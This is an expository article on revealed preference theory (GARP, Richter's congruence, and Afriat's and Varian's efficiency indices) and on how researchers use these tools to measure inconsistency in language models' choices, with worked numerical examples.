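# Measuring inconsistency in language models' choices with Afriat's and Varian's indices

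## Choices, menus and what it takes to fit a single ordering

Revealed preference theory is the branch of economics that infers preferences from choices. It was first applied to shoppers. Given a record of purchases and the prices at the time, an economist can check whether one fixed ranking could explain every purchase. If none could, indices developed by the economists Sydney Afriat and Hal Varian measure how far the purchases are from fitting one. Researchers now run similar checks on language models, because people have started letting them make choices such as which draft to send or which investment to buy.

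Suppose a company has a model choose among three draft replies to a customer. When shown two drafts at a time, the model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. When shown all three at once, it picks B, which it had turned down when A was the only alternative. The company cannot say which draft the model thinks best. If it runs a knockout instead, the winner depends on which pair goes first. C wins if the first match is A against B, A wins if it is B against C, and B wins if it is C against A.

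Circles of this kind occur in real data. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave the open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment, in which a runaway car must hit one of two people. The model chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

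A menu is the set of options offered in one choice, and a menu of two is a pair. An ordering ranks all the options. It is complete, meaning that of any two options one ranks higher or the two tie, and transitive, meaning that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. Choices are rationalisable when someone using one fixed ordering could have made them all by picking the best option on each menu.

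A choice can be rationalisable without being sensible. Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, imagines someone with a great fear of odd numbers, who ranks $2 above $1,001 and $1,001 above $1. Offered all three sums, that person takes the $2, and the choice is rationalisable because it follows the ranking.

If a chooser is allowed to be indifferent between all options, every record of choices passes the test, because any pick from any menu is then a best option. Every result below rules this out in some way. For drafts A, B and C, the simplest way is to treat each pick as strict, so that the picked draft ranks above the others rather than level with them.

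### Pairs and larger menus

The company's model went wrong in two ways, and they need different experiments to find them. The circle in the pairs is a cycle, the mark of intransitivity, and comparing two drafts at a time is enough to expose it. Menu dependence is a change in how two options are ranked, or in the odds between them, when other options come or go, and it shows only when someone compares menus of different sizes. The second failure can occur without the first:

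| Menu | Fits the ordering A, B, C | Cycle | Menu dependence alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B | A | A | A |
| B, C | B | B | B |
| A, C | A | C | A |
| A, B, C | A | any pick | B |

In the last column, the choices from pairs fit the ordering A above B above C, so a researcher who tested only pairs would find this chooser perfectly consistent. But the chooser picks B from the menu of all three, and no ordering that puts A above B allows that. In the cycle column, no single ordering fits the choices, whatever the chooser picks from the full menu, because each draft loses to one of the others in a pair.

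Checking only the pairwise choices can miss many inconsistencies. Leaving ties aside, there are eight ways to answer the three pairs and three ways to choose from the full menu, which gives twenty-four possible records. Six fit an ordering, and six contain a cycle among the pairs. In the other twelve, the pairwise choices are transitive, but the pick from the full menu contradicts them.

Models usually give probabilities rather than single fixed answers, so menu dependence can also appear as a change in the odds between two options. The benchmark is an axiom from the psychologist Duncan Luce. Each option has a positive strength, and the chance of picking it is its strength divided by the total strength of all options on the menu. If A has strength 2 and B has strength 1, the odds are two to one on every menu that includes both. Economists call these constant odds independence of irrelevant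 alternatives.

Luce's rule is a stronger requirement than rationalisability, and sometimes an unreasonable one. If a chooser picks A over B two thirds of the time, adding an exact copy of B to the menu cuts A's chance to a half under the rule, even though the copy offers nothing new. A chooser could sensibly keep picking A two thirds of the time and split the rest between the two copies, but this would change the odds of A against B from two to one to four to one. A shift in odds is therefore weaker evidence of inconsistency than an outright reversal, and its weight depends on which option was added.

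In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of risk). When two comparisons implied a third, the models' choices matched the implied result at rates between 0.857 and 1.000. Buchanan and Foster then added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than both of the others. Their score for this test is 1 if the odds between the original two stay the same and 0.5 if they change threefold, and the models' averages ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. The ranking of the original two mostly stayed the same while the strength of the preference changed, so the shift would change an actual choice only when the models preferred the two portfolios almost equally.

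Text options behave in a similar way. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list. They asked it to sort customer queries by topic, first offering the correct label and its strongest competitor, then adding a label from an unrelated subject. The added label received at most 0.1% of the probability, but it changed the odds between the other two by a typical factor of about 1.2, somewhat more than the variation between identical calls. The effect is small, but it can't be explained by the added label being a copy or near-copy of one of the others.

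### Bundles, prices and GARP

Prices and income define a shopper's menu, so economists seldom write it out as a list. A bundle x is a list of quantities, one for each good. With prices p, the bundle costs p·x, the sum of each price times the matching quantity. With income w, the menu is the budget set, which contains all the bundles for which p·x ≤ w. An observation t consists of the prices pₜ and the bundle xₜ that the shopper took, and economists usually set income equal to what the shopper spent, pₜ·xₜ.

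If xₛ cost no more than xₜ at the prices of observation t (pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ), then xₜ is directly revealed preferred to xₛ, because the buyer chose xₜ when xₛ was also affordable. If xₛ cost strictly less, the preference is strict, because the buyer could have bought xₛ and had money left over. A chain of these preferences makes the first bundle indirectly revealed preferred to the last. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids any chain that returns to its first bundle and includes a strict preference.

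A buyer spends 10 a week on tea and coffee. In the first week tea costs 2 and coffee costs 1, and the buyer takes 4 units of tea and 2 of coffee. In the second week the prices swap, and the buyer takes 2 of tea and 4 of coffee. The second bundle would have cost 8 at first-week prices, so the first is strictly revealed preferred to the second. The first bundle would have cost 8 at second-week prices, so the second is also strictly revealed preferred to the first, which violates GARP. If the buyer had instead taken 2 of tea and 6 of coffee in the first week, and 6 of tea and 2 of coffee in the second, each bundle would have cost 14 in the other week. That is more than the buyer spent, so neither bundle would have been revealed preferred to the other.

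Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) note in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that with only two goods, any violation includes a pair of observations that conflict with each other. There must be at least three goods for a longer chain of observations to form a cycle when every pair is consistent.

GARP is plainly necessary for a buyer who always takes the best affordable bundle. Let U be the buyer's utility function, a score that rises with the quantities. A forbidden chain would give U(x₁) ≥ U(x₂) ≥ … > U(x₁), a number greater than itself. Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is also sufficient, which is much less obvious. In the survey's version, the following statements are equivalent for any finite record of purchases:

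1. Some ordering rationalises the purchases, and under that ordering every bundle has a better one arbitrarily close to it.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every two observations s and t.
4. A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalises the purchases.

The inequalities in the third statement are linear, so a computer can quickly check whether they have a solution. The number uₜ can be read as the utility of xₜ, the bundle bought at t, and λₜ as the value of one more unit of money then. Under the inequalities, no other purchased bundle can be worth more than xₜ plus the value of the extra money it would have cost at t. For the tea and coffee purchases, the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because λ₁ and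 λ₂ must be positive.

When the numbers do exist, they supply the utility function directly: U(x) is the smallest of the values uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) over all observations t. To see that it works, take any bundle y that the buyer could afford at observation t. Then pₜ·(y − xₜ) is zero or negative, so U(y) is at most uₜ. The inequalities guarantee that U(xₜ) is at least uₜ. So xₜ is at least as good as anything else in the budget set. (The hard part of the proof is getting from GARP to the numbers. Dziewulski and colleagues do it by sorting the bundles into ranks by revealed preference and assigning the numbers one rank at a time.)

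The theorem shows that if any ordering of the first kind fits, then a continuous and concave utility function fits too, so no finite set of purchases from such budgets can be evidence against continuity or concavity. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), which proposes these tests for evaluating and training language models, points out a further consequence, that a model which passes GARP cannot fail any other test of the same standard on the same data.

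The theorem does, however, depend on assumptions about shopping. Budgets must be linear, so that the tenth unit of a good costs the same as the first, though later work by Forges and Minelli relaxed this with a modified form of GARP. For any bundle, there must be a better one nearby, a weak form of "more is better" that rules out universal indifference. The buyer must spend the whole budget, because otherwise pₜ·xₜ understates what was on the menu. Goods must also be available in any fraction of a unit, a condition that finite menus violate.

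### Menus without prices

Draft replies have no prices, and two drafts can't be averaged to make another, so a different theorem covers them. In *Revealed Preference Theory*, Richter (1966) asked when choices from arbitrary menus fit an ordering. The options can be anything, and the menus can be any collection of non-empty sets of options.

For each menu, let the choice set contain every option that the chooser finds acceptable there. Say that x is weakly revealed preferred to y if x is in the choice set of some menu that also offers y, and strictly revealed preferred if y is outside that choice set. Richter's congruence condition, like GARP, rules out any cycle of revealed preferences in which at least one is strict. By Richter's theorem, congruence holds exactly when some complete and transitive ordering ranks the options in each menu's choice set, and no others, as the best on that menu.

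If every choice set holds a single option, each step between different options is strict, and the condition can be checked by drawing an arrow from each picked option to every other option on that menu. The choices are rationalisable if and only if no path of arrows leads back to its start. The cycle A, B, C fails in three steps. The chooser in the last column of the table fails in two, with an arrow from A to B (the pair) and an arrow from B to A (the full menu). Congruence therefore detects both intransitivity and menu dependence, provided that the data include menus of more than one size.

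Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2013) compare the two theorems in *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*. Afriat's condition can't be stated without prices and quantities, while Richter's needs only sets. But Afriat's theorem requires just one observed purchase from each budget, while Richter's requires the entire choice set from each menu. An observer who sees one draft picked from three does not know whether the other two were worse or just as good. Without prices or a rule that more is better, universal indifference can again explain any choice, and the only way to rule it out is to assume that the chosen draft was the only acceptable one.

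That assumption is awkward for a chooser whose answers vary. Border gives the example of someone who chooses a burrito at a cafeteria on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and sushi on Wednesday. This could be one choice set with three dishes, three separate choices, or a single plan for the week. The same question arises when a language model is sampled three times on the same menu, and researchers mostly settle it by convention.

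### Getting choices out of a model

The standard format is the forced choice. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of 23 models, used a widely copied version. The prompt describes two states of the world (one is "You receive a pet parrot") and instructs the model to choose the one it would prefer by responding with only "A" or "B". The model may not refuse or call a tie.

A single answer is weak evidence, because models draw their words at random from a probability distribution and also tend to favour an option for its place in the list (position bias). Researchers therefore ask repeatedly and swap the order. Chawla and colleagues showed every pair from sets of 50 items in both orders and under four wordings, with random labels on the options and several samples of each version. The share of answers that favour A over B is then used as the measure of preference, and A ranks higher if that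 share is above one half. This convention is reasonable, but it can't distinguish a model that always picks the first option from one that has no preference and answers at random, because both end up near one half.

Before it produces each token, a language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. For models with downloadable weights, Buchanan and Foster read the scores for the tokens "A" and "B" in a single pass, without sampling. For closed models, they used repeated draws, or token probabilities where the provider reveals them.

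Token scores also make position bias easy to subtract. If label A leads label B by 3 in one layout and still leads by 1 after the two portfolios trade places, half the difference between those leads, 1, is due to the portfolios, and the remaining 2 of the original lead is due to position. This correction matters a great deal, because when Buchanan and Foster put the same portfolio under both labels, several models gave nearly all the probability to one label. However, a one-token answer leaves no room for reasoning, and Llama 3.1 70B placed about a quarter of its probability on tokens that were neither label.

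In all of this work, the model's answer has no consequences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made the choice binding. Each of their twenty models named one of two tasks on the first line and then had to carry it out. The tasks included sorting a list alphabetically and answering a stranger's question. The order of the options was random, and the statistical model that turned choices into scores included a separate term for position. Wang and colleagues call the results revealed preferences, in contrast to the stated preferences of *Utility Engineering*.

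Those two studies measure coherence by how often three randomly chosen options form a cycle. This measure uses only choices between pairs, so a model could score perfectly on it and still make the choices shown in the last column of the table.

To apply GARP itself, a researcher has to give the model a budget. Andrews suggests a prompt that states a role, a list of prices and an income, then asks the model to allocate the income across the goods. The researcher repeats this for many rounds at different prices. The role should stay fixed within a batch, since a model can reasonably buy different goods when playing a retired investor than when playing a student. But if rewording the same budget changes what the model buys, Andrews counts the resulting violations against the model.

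Whatever the format, GARP and congruence are pass-or-fail tests. Fifty items allow 1,225 pairs, and a model that slips on one near-tie among them fails, as in all likelihood does a model that flips a coin for every pair. With that many choices almost any real chooser will fail somewhere, so it is more useful to measure how badly it fails. One way is to look at how much money was at stake. The tea and coffee buyer spent 10 each week when the other week's bundle cost 8, and Afriat's index starts from that gap.

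## Afriat's index: how far budgets must shrink to remove the cycles

Suppose an economist looks at the tea and coffee purchases and counts only the passed-over bundles that cost 7 or less. Neither bundle is then revealed preferred to the other, so the contradiction disappears. With a limit of 9, it remains. The change comes at 8, which is 0.8 of the 10 that the buyer spent each week, so Afriat's index for these purchases is 0.8.

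Afriat proposed the index in 1973, six years after the theorem. Economists also call it the critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI. Dziewulski and colleagues describe it as arguably the most common measure of departures from rationality.

Afriat's index uses a fraction e between 0 and 1 to shrink every budget. At level e, xₜ is directly revealed preferred to xₛ if pₜ·xₛ ≤ e(pₜ·xₜ), which means that xₛ would have cost at most a fraction e of what the buyer spent on xₜ. If it would have cost less than that, the preference is strict. e-GARP is GARP applied to these preferences, and e = 1 gives ordinary GARP. Lowering e can only remove comparisons, so purchases that pass at one level also pass at every lower level. Afriat's index is the value of e below which the purchases pass and above which they fail, or 1 if they pass at every level.

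Purchases satisfy e-GARP exactly when some strictly increasing utility function ranks each purchased bundle at least as high as every bundle that cost no more than e times what the buyer spent on that purchase. At e = 0.8, for example, the function may rank another bundle the buyer could have afforded above the purchased one, but only if that bundle cost more than 80% of what the buyer spent.

The linear inequalities from Afriat's theorem still apply, but with xₜ multiplied by e. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, write them as uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − e xₜ). For the tea and coffee purchases, this gives u₂ ≤ u₁ + λ₁(8 − 10e) and u₁ ≤ u₂ + λ₂(8 − 10e). Adding them gives 0 ≤ (λ₁ + λ₂)(8 − 10e), which is possible only if e is 0.8 or less.

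### Computing the index

Two purchases are easy to check by eye, but longer records need an algorithm. Suppose a buyer takes one kilo of something each week, at these prices:

| Week | Coffee | Tea | Cocoa | Bought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 12 | coffee |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 9 | tea |
| 3 | 7 | 12 | 10 | cocoa |

The buyer spends 10 every week. No two weeks contradict each other, because whenever one purchase was affordable in the other's week, the reverse was not true. But the buyer took coffee when tea was cheaper, tea when cocoa was cheaper, and cocoa when coffee was cheaper, so the three weeks together violate GARP. The algorithm finds this as follows:

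1. For every two observations t and s, compute the cost ratio pₜ·xₛ / pₜ·xₜ and enter it in row t, column s of a matrix.
2. Choose a value of e and mark every cell whose ratio is at most e. These are the direct preferences at level e.
3. Extend the marks to chains. If the cells (t, r) and (r, s) both have marks, mark (t, s) as well. Warshall's algorithm completes this step, called taking the transitive closure, by trying each observation once as the middle one.
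4. Look for a marked cell (t, s) where the original ratio in the opposite cell, (s, t), is strictly below e. If there is one, e-GARP fails.
5. Try a higher e after a pass and a lower e after a failure.

The last step usually uses binary search, which halves the remaining interval each time. In the example, the purchases pass at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, fail at 0.9375 and 0.90625, and the search converges to 0.9. Twenty halvings find the index to within about a millionth.

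The index can also be computed exactly. Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, note that the strict comparisons change only when e crosses one of the cost ratios in the matrix. The only candidates for the index are therefore the ratios no greater than 1, and T observations have at most T² of them. The index is the largest candidate at which the strict preferences alone form no loop. With 25 purchases there are at most 601 different candidates, so a binary search through the sorted list needs about ten tests. In the coffee, tea and cocoa example, the candidates are 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.

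### The weakest link

The 0.9 in that example is the cost ratio of one step in the cycle. The three ratios are 0.6 (tea against coffee in week 1), 0.9 (cocoa against tea in week 2) and 0.7 (coffee against cocoa in week 3). As e falls from 1 to 0.9, all three preferences remain. Just below 0.9, cocoa no longer counts as affordable in week 2, which breaks the cycle even though the other two preferences remain.

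The same thing happens with any cycle. While e is greater than every ratio in it, every step is a strict preference and e-GARP fails. Once e is below the largest ratio, that step is gone. A cycle therefore breaks at its largest ratio, which belongs to the step where the buyer passed up the smallest saving. The purchases as a whole pass only when every cycle has broken, so the cycle that lasts longest as e falls decides the result:

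index = the minimum, over all cycles, of the largest pₜ·xₛ / pₜ·xₜ in the cycle,

or 1 if there is no cycle of revealed preferences.

Chen and colleagues define the index another way, by looking for the ranking that best fits the choices. They consider every ranking of the purchased bundles that respects "more is better". For each observation, they find the cheapest purchased bundle that ranks at least as high as the one the buyer took, and divide its cost by what the buyer spent. The lowest ratio is the ranking's score, and the index is the highest score that any ranking can get. In the example, the best ranking puts cocoa first, coffee second and tea third. With this ranking, the buyer chose correctly in weeks 1 and 3. In week 2 the buyer paid 10 for tea when cocoa, which ranks higher, cost 9, so the score is 0.9.

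The weakest-link form shows how much information the index discards. If tea had cost 1 in week 1 instead of 6, the buyer would have passed up a far larger saving that week, but the index would still be 0.9. A buyer with one cycle can get the same score as a buyer with a hundred if their worst cycles are equally bad. New purchases can add cycles but can't remove any, so the index can only fall or stay the same as the record grows, and a score of 0.95 is more impressive from 100 purchases than from 10.

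### What a score of 0.8 means

In *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, Echenique (2021) raises doubts about how people interpret the index, using an example with two purchases. At prices (0.5, 1) the buyer chooses the bundle (0.4, 0.8), and at prices (1, 0.5) the bundle (1, 0). Each purchase costs 1. The second bundle would have cost 0.5 at the first prices, and the first would have cost 0.8 at the second prices. The only cycle therefore has ratios of 0.5 and 0.8, and the index is the larger of the two, 0.8.

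(Strictly speaking, there is no largest e that passes here. At exactly e = 0.8, the first bundle is still strictly preferred to the second and the second is still weakly preferred to the first, so e-GARP fails. It holds at every lower value. This is why formal definitions use a supremum, the smallest number that no passing value of e exceeds.)

On the most common reading, this buyer wasted 20% of their income. Chen and colleagues similarly describe the index as measuring the fraction of the budget that the consumer misspends. Echenique thinks this reading is questionable, and the example suggests why. The buyer spent 2 in total, but taking the first bundle both times would have cost 1.8, a saving of 10%. Buying each bundle at the other's prices would have cost 1.3, a saving of 35% for the same goods. It isn't obvious why 20% should be the right figure for the waste.

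Polisson and Quah reply that the index has a precise meaning in terms of cost. Given a utility function, each purchase has a minimum cost, which is the least money that would have bought at least as much utility. Purchases are cost-rationalisable at level e if, for some utility function, this minimum is at least e times the actual spending for every purchase. Polisson and Quah prove that for continuous, strictly increasing utility functions, this is equivalent to the earlier requirement on shrunken budgets. One direction holds because, if a bundle as good as xₜ cost less than e times the spending, the shrunken budget would also contain a slightly larger bundle that is better than xₜ, which the earlier requirement rules out.

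On this reading, an index of 0.8 means two things. Whatever continuous and increasing utility function the buyer has, they could have got the same utility for about 20% less money on at least one purchase. And for some such function, they could not have saved noticeably more than 20% on any purchase without losing utility. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) combines these in one formula, in which the index's shortfall from 1 is the smallest value, over all utility functions, of the largest share overspent on any one purchase.

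In Echenique's example, if the buyer likes the first bundle at least as much as the second, the second purchase was a mistake, because 0.8 would have bought something at least as good. If the buyer likes the second bundle at least as much, the first purchase was the mistake, and the buyer wasted at least half of that budget by spending 1 instead of 0.5. The index uses the case with less waste, so the 20% is the overspending on the worst purchase under the most favourable assumption about what the buyer wants. Under that assumption the first purchase can be free of waste, so the overall loss is 0.2 out of 2, which gives the total of 1.8.

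The total of 1.3 does not by itself show inconsistency, because a perfectly consistent buyer can also save money by swapping. In an example from Polisson and Quah, someone buys one unit each of two goods when both cost 1, and two units of each when both cost 2. These purchases satisfy GARP and cost 10 in all. Buying the larger bundle at the lower prices and the smaller one at the higher prices would have cost only 8. But the second purchase might be for a holiday, when the buyer wants more food even though it costs more. Cost efficiency depends only on whether the buyer could have reached the same utility on each occasion for less money.

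Polisson and Quah see no difficulty in interpreting the index. They are right that it has an exact meaning, but "20% of income wasted" is a poor summary of it. The 20% applies to one purchase, not to all income, and the true waste on that purchase may be greater. The word "wasted" also fits a household better than a laboratory subject. A household that overpays for groceries has less to spend on everything else. In a laboratory, an index of 0.8 means the experimenter could have cut the subject's budget by about 20% in some round without necessarily making the subject worse off.

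### The index as a limit on perception

A buyer might also score below 1 because similar bundles are hard to tell apart. *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency index* (Dziewulski, 2018) applies the Weber-Fechner law from psychology to bundles. Under this law, people can't distinguish two intensities of a stimulus, such as two weights, unless the ratio between them is large enough. A buyer has a noticeable difference of λ, a number above 1, if multiplying any bundle by λ or more makes it noticeably better. The buyer never takes a bundle when a noticeably better one is affordable, but may overlook one that is only slightly better.

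Suppose this buyer takes xₜ when even λxₛ, a scaled-up version of xₛ, is affordable. The buyer can't have found λxₛ noticeably better than xₜ. But λxₛ is noticeably better than xₛ, so xₜ must really rank above xₛ. If λxₛ is too expensive, the choice doesn't show this, since xₛ might be a little better than xₜ without the buyer having noticed. The bundle λxₛ is affordable exactly when xₛ costs no more than 1/λ of the spending, so these are the same comparisons as in e-GARP at e = 1/λ. Dziewulski proves that the smallest λ that can explain the purchases is 1 divided by Afriat's index. An index of 0.8 corresponds to a λ of 1.25, meaning that a bundle has to be 25% larger before the buyer is sure to notice the difference.

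Dziewulski recalculated the results of a 2014 experiment by Choi and colleagues, in which 1,182 Dutch adults each made 25 choices. Each choice divided a budget between two securities, one of which would pay out depending on which of two equally likely events occurred. The choices of 951 people violated GARP, and the average index was 0.881. In Dziewulski's terms, the median person needed a difference of 7.5% to tell two portfolios apart, which is believable as a limit on perception. But a tenth of the participants needed a difference of 48% or more. It is hard to believe that so many adults can't see that one portfolio is almost 50% larger than another, so carelessness or confusion about the task seems more likely for them. The choices alone can't show which explanation is right, because both fit the same data.

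### Less stable preferences and a higher score

Researchers often use the index to compare people. In the Dutch experiment, for example, Choi and colleagues found that people whose index was one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth. Such comparisons assume that a person with a higher index is more consistent.

In Echenique's counterexample, a buyer makes two purchases from four goods, and the buyer's preferences change between the two purchases. The squared distance between the old and new preferences is 1 + 4θ², where θ controls the size of the change, so a larger θ means less stable preferences. Yet the index is 5/12 + θ/6, which also rises with θ.

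The following example produces these two formulas. Suppose the buyer has an income of 1 each time, and let θ be between 0 and ½. In the first purchase, the buyer spends ½ + θ on good 1 and ½ − θ on good 2. The buyer's tastes then move to the other two goods, so in the second purchase the buyer spends ½ + θ on good 3 and ½ − θ on good 4. The squared distance between the two lists of spending shares is 2(½ + θ)² + 2(½ − θ)², which equals 1 + 4θ².

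Let the prices be (2, 3, 1, 1) for the first purchase and (1, 1, 2, 3) for the second. Good 3 costs half as much at the first prices as at the second, and good 4 costs a third as much. The second bundle would therefore have cost (½ + θ)/2 + (½ − θ)/3 = 5/12 + θ/6 at the first prices. By symmetry, the first bundle would have cost the same amount at the second prices. Both steps of the cycle have the ratio 5/12 + θ/6, so this is the index.

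| θ | Squared distance between preferences | Afriat's index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.417 |
| ¼ | 1.25 | 0.458 |
| ½ | 2 | 0.5 |

A larger θ moves spending towards the goods whose prices changed twofold and away from those whose prices changed threefold. The buyer then misses a smaller saving, so the index rises even though preferences have shifted further. If we swap the twofold and threefold price changes but keep the buyers' tastes the same, the index becomes 5/12 − θ/6 and the ranking of the buyers reverses.

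The problem remains even when everyone faces the same prices, as all the buyers in the table do. One can fairly defend the index as a measure of money lost at the prices the buyer faced, not of the stability of preferences. But researchers who call one person "more rational" than another because of a higher index usually mean something closer to stability, and the counterexample shows that they need a further argument for that.

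### A perfect score for inconsistent choices

The index can also equal 1 when GARP fails. In a simple example from Chen and colleagues, a buyer chooses the bundle (4, 4) at prices (2, 1) and the bundle (2, 5) at prices (1, 2), spending 12 each time. At the first prices, (2, 5) would have cost only 9, so (4, 4) is strictly revealed preferred to it. At the second prices, (4, 4) would have cost exactly 12, so (2, 5) is revealed preferred to it, but only weakly. These two preferences form a cycle, which violates GARP because one of them is strict.

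The cycle has ratios of 0.75 and 1. It disappears as soon as e drops below 1, because (4, 4) is then no longer affordable at the second prices. The supremum is therefore 1, the same as for a buyer with no violations. An index of 1 together with a violation always involves a tie like this one, where some bundle cost exactly as much as the one the buyer chose.

Ties can be common. In *A caveat for the application of the critical cost efficiency index*, Murphy and Banerjee (2015) call these cases cost efficient violations and find that they made up most violations in three of the four studies they reviewed. Round numbers are a likely cause, since budgets with whole-number prices often cross at bundles that subjects can pick, as they do at (4, 4). Murphy and Banerjee suggest changes to experimental design that would make ties rarer.

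Such a violation arguably hardly matters, because if the buyer had taken slightly less of good 1 and spent the money on good 2, the first bundle would have cost more than 12 at the second prices and GARP would have held. Still, no continuous and increasing utility function fits the actual choices. Under any such function the buyer lost some money, though the loss can be arbitrarily small. A buyer with many tied cycles also gets the same perfect score as a buyer with one. Other indices share this problem. Chen and colleagues prove that any index that changes continuously with the data must give some GARP violations a perfect score.

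For Andrews, who proposes 1 minus the index as the penalty for language models, a perfect score for inconsistent choices would be a loophole. Andrews proves that random prices close it. The lemma assumes the following:

- The prices for each observation come from a continuous distribution, independently of the prices for the others.
- Each choice depends only on its own prices and income.
- Income is fixed, or random but independent of prices.
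- The buyer spends the whole budget.

Under these conditions, with probability one, the index equals 1 exactly when GARP holds.

The proof relies on ties having probability zero. Suppose that the buyer took (4, 4) in one observation, and that income in another is 12. A tie occurs only if (4, 4) costs exactly 12 at the other observation's prices, which means 4p₁ + 4p₂ = 12, or p₁ + p₂ = 3. These price pairs lie on a single line, and a random point in the plane has zero chance of landing exactly on a given line. With more goods the line becomes a plane or a hyperplane, and the chance is still zero. A finite record contains finitely many pairs of observations, so the chance of a tie anywhere in it is also zero. Without ties, every step in a violation of GARP is strict, so every ratio in the cycle, including the largest, is below 1. The index is therefore below 1 too.

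The conditions are easy to break by accident. If a model answers all the rounds in one conversation, its later choices can depend on earlier prices. Andrews suggests having a second model design new budgets based on the first model's performance so far, but those prices would no longer be independent. Prices in whole cents don't have a continuous distribution, so ties can occur, though rarely.

Near-ties remain possible even when all the conditions hold. If good 2 had cost 2.01 instead of 2 in the second observation of the last example, with the bundles unchanged, the first bundle would have cost 12.04 and the buyer would have spent 12.05, so GARP would fail and the index would be about 0.999. At a price of 1.99, the first bundle would have cost slightly more than the buyer spent, and GARP would hold. The index rounds to 1.00 in both cases if reported to two decimals, so the result of the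 GARP test is worth reporting next to it.

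## Varian's measures: a separate adjustment for each choice

Afriat's index applies the same fraction to every budget, so the worst cycle alone determines the score. This is also a problem in practice. Echenique's *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* cites 2018 work by Opatrny in which a single observation was often responsible for a low score.

Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, gave each purchase t its own fraction eₜ. Bundle xₜ is then directly revealed preferred to xₛ if pₜ·xₛ ≤ eₜ(pₜ·xₜ), and strictly so if the inequality is strict. A fraction of 1 keeps every comparison that purchase t reveals, and a fraction of 0 removes them all. Many lists of fractions restore GARP (a list of zeros always does), and Varian's index is the smallest total adjustment among them, where the adjustment to purchase t is 1 − eₜ. Unlike Afriat's index, it has 0 as the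 perfect score, and larger numbers mean less consistent choices.

Take the buyer of coffee, tea and cocoa from the previous section, whose cycle had cost ratios of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7. The cheapest repair is to lower the fraction for week 2 to just below 0.9 and leave the other two weeks at 1. The adjustments add up to 0.1, or 0.033 per week. (Because of the tie at exactly 0.9, formal definitions use an infimum, the largest number that no workable total goes below.)

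For a single cycle, Varian's adjustments are no more informative than Afriat's index, because a larger missed saving in week 1 would change neither. With more cycles, the two can differ. If the buyer's later choices formed a second, unconnected cycle that breaks at 0.95, Afriat's index would stay at 0.9, but the sum of the adjustments would rise to 0.15.

### Adding up the adjustments

The adjustments can be combined into a total in several ways. Varian's own example was the sum of their squares. In *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues express the common choices as minimising (Σ(1 − eₜ)^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ is at least 1. With ρ = 1 this is the plain sum, and with ρ = 2 it is the square root of the sum of squares. As ρ grows without limit, only the largest adjustment counts. Lowering every other fraction to the same level then does not increase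 the minimised value, so a single fraction can apply to all purchases, and the result is 1 minus Afriat's index.

Echenique's example of two buyers, Alice and Bob, shows how much this choice matters. Each spends an income of 1 on two goods in each of ten periods. Prices are (1/3, 1) in odd periods and (1/2, 1/2) in even periods. Under their usual preference, both buyers spend 10% of their income on good 1 and 90% on good 2. Under a second preference, they reverse these shares. Alice follows the second preference only in period 10, while Bob follows it in every even period.

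| Bundle | Who buys it | Cost at odd-period prices | Cost at even-period prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.3, 0.9) | both, in odd periods | 1 | 0.6 |
| (0.2, 1.8) | Alice, in periods 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 1.87 | 1 |
| (1.8, 0.2) | Alice in period 10, Bob in all even periods | 0.8 | 1 |

In odd periods, both buyers choose (0.3, 0.9) when (1.8, 0.2) would have cost only 0.8. When they later choose (1.8, 0.2), (0.3, 0.9) would have cost only 0.6. Every cycle therefore breaks at 0.8, so both buyers score 0.8 on Afriat's index, although Alice is consistent nine times out of ten.

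With separate fractions, there are two ways to repair Alice's record. One is to lower the fraction for period 10 to just below 0.6. The other is to lower the fractions for all five odd periods to just below 0.8, since period 10 conflicts with each of them. For Bob, every odd period conflicts with every even period, so one whole set of five has to give way, and the odd periods are cheaper. The adjustments over the ten periods come to:

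| Rule for combining adjustments | Lower period 10 only (works for Alice) | Lower all odd periods (works for both) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Mean of squares | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| Largest | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Alice's Varian index is the smaller number in each row, and Bob's is always the number in the last column. Under the mean, Alice scores 0.04 and Bob 0.10, so Bob looks two and a half times as inconsistent. Under the mean of squares, Alice scores 0.016 and Bob 0.020, so Bob's score is only a quarter higher, because squaring gives more weight to Alice's one large adjustment than to Bob's five small ones. With any power ρ above about 2.32 (the point where 2^ρ reaches 5), lowering the odd periods gives the smaller score for Alice too, and the two buyers tie.

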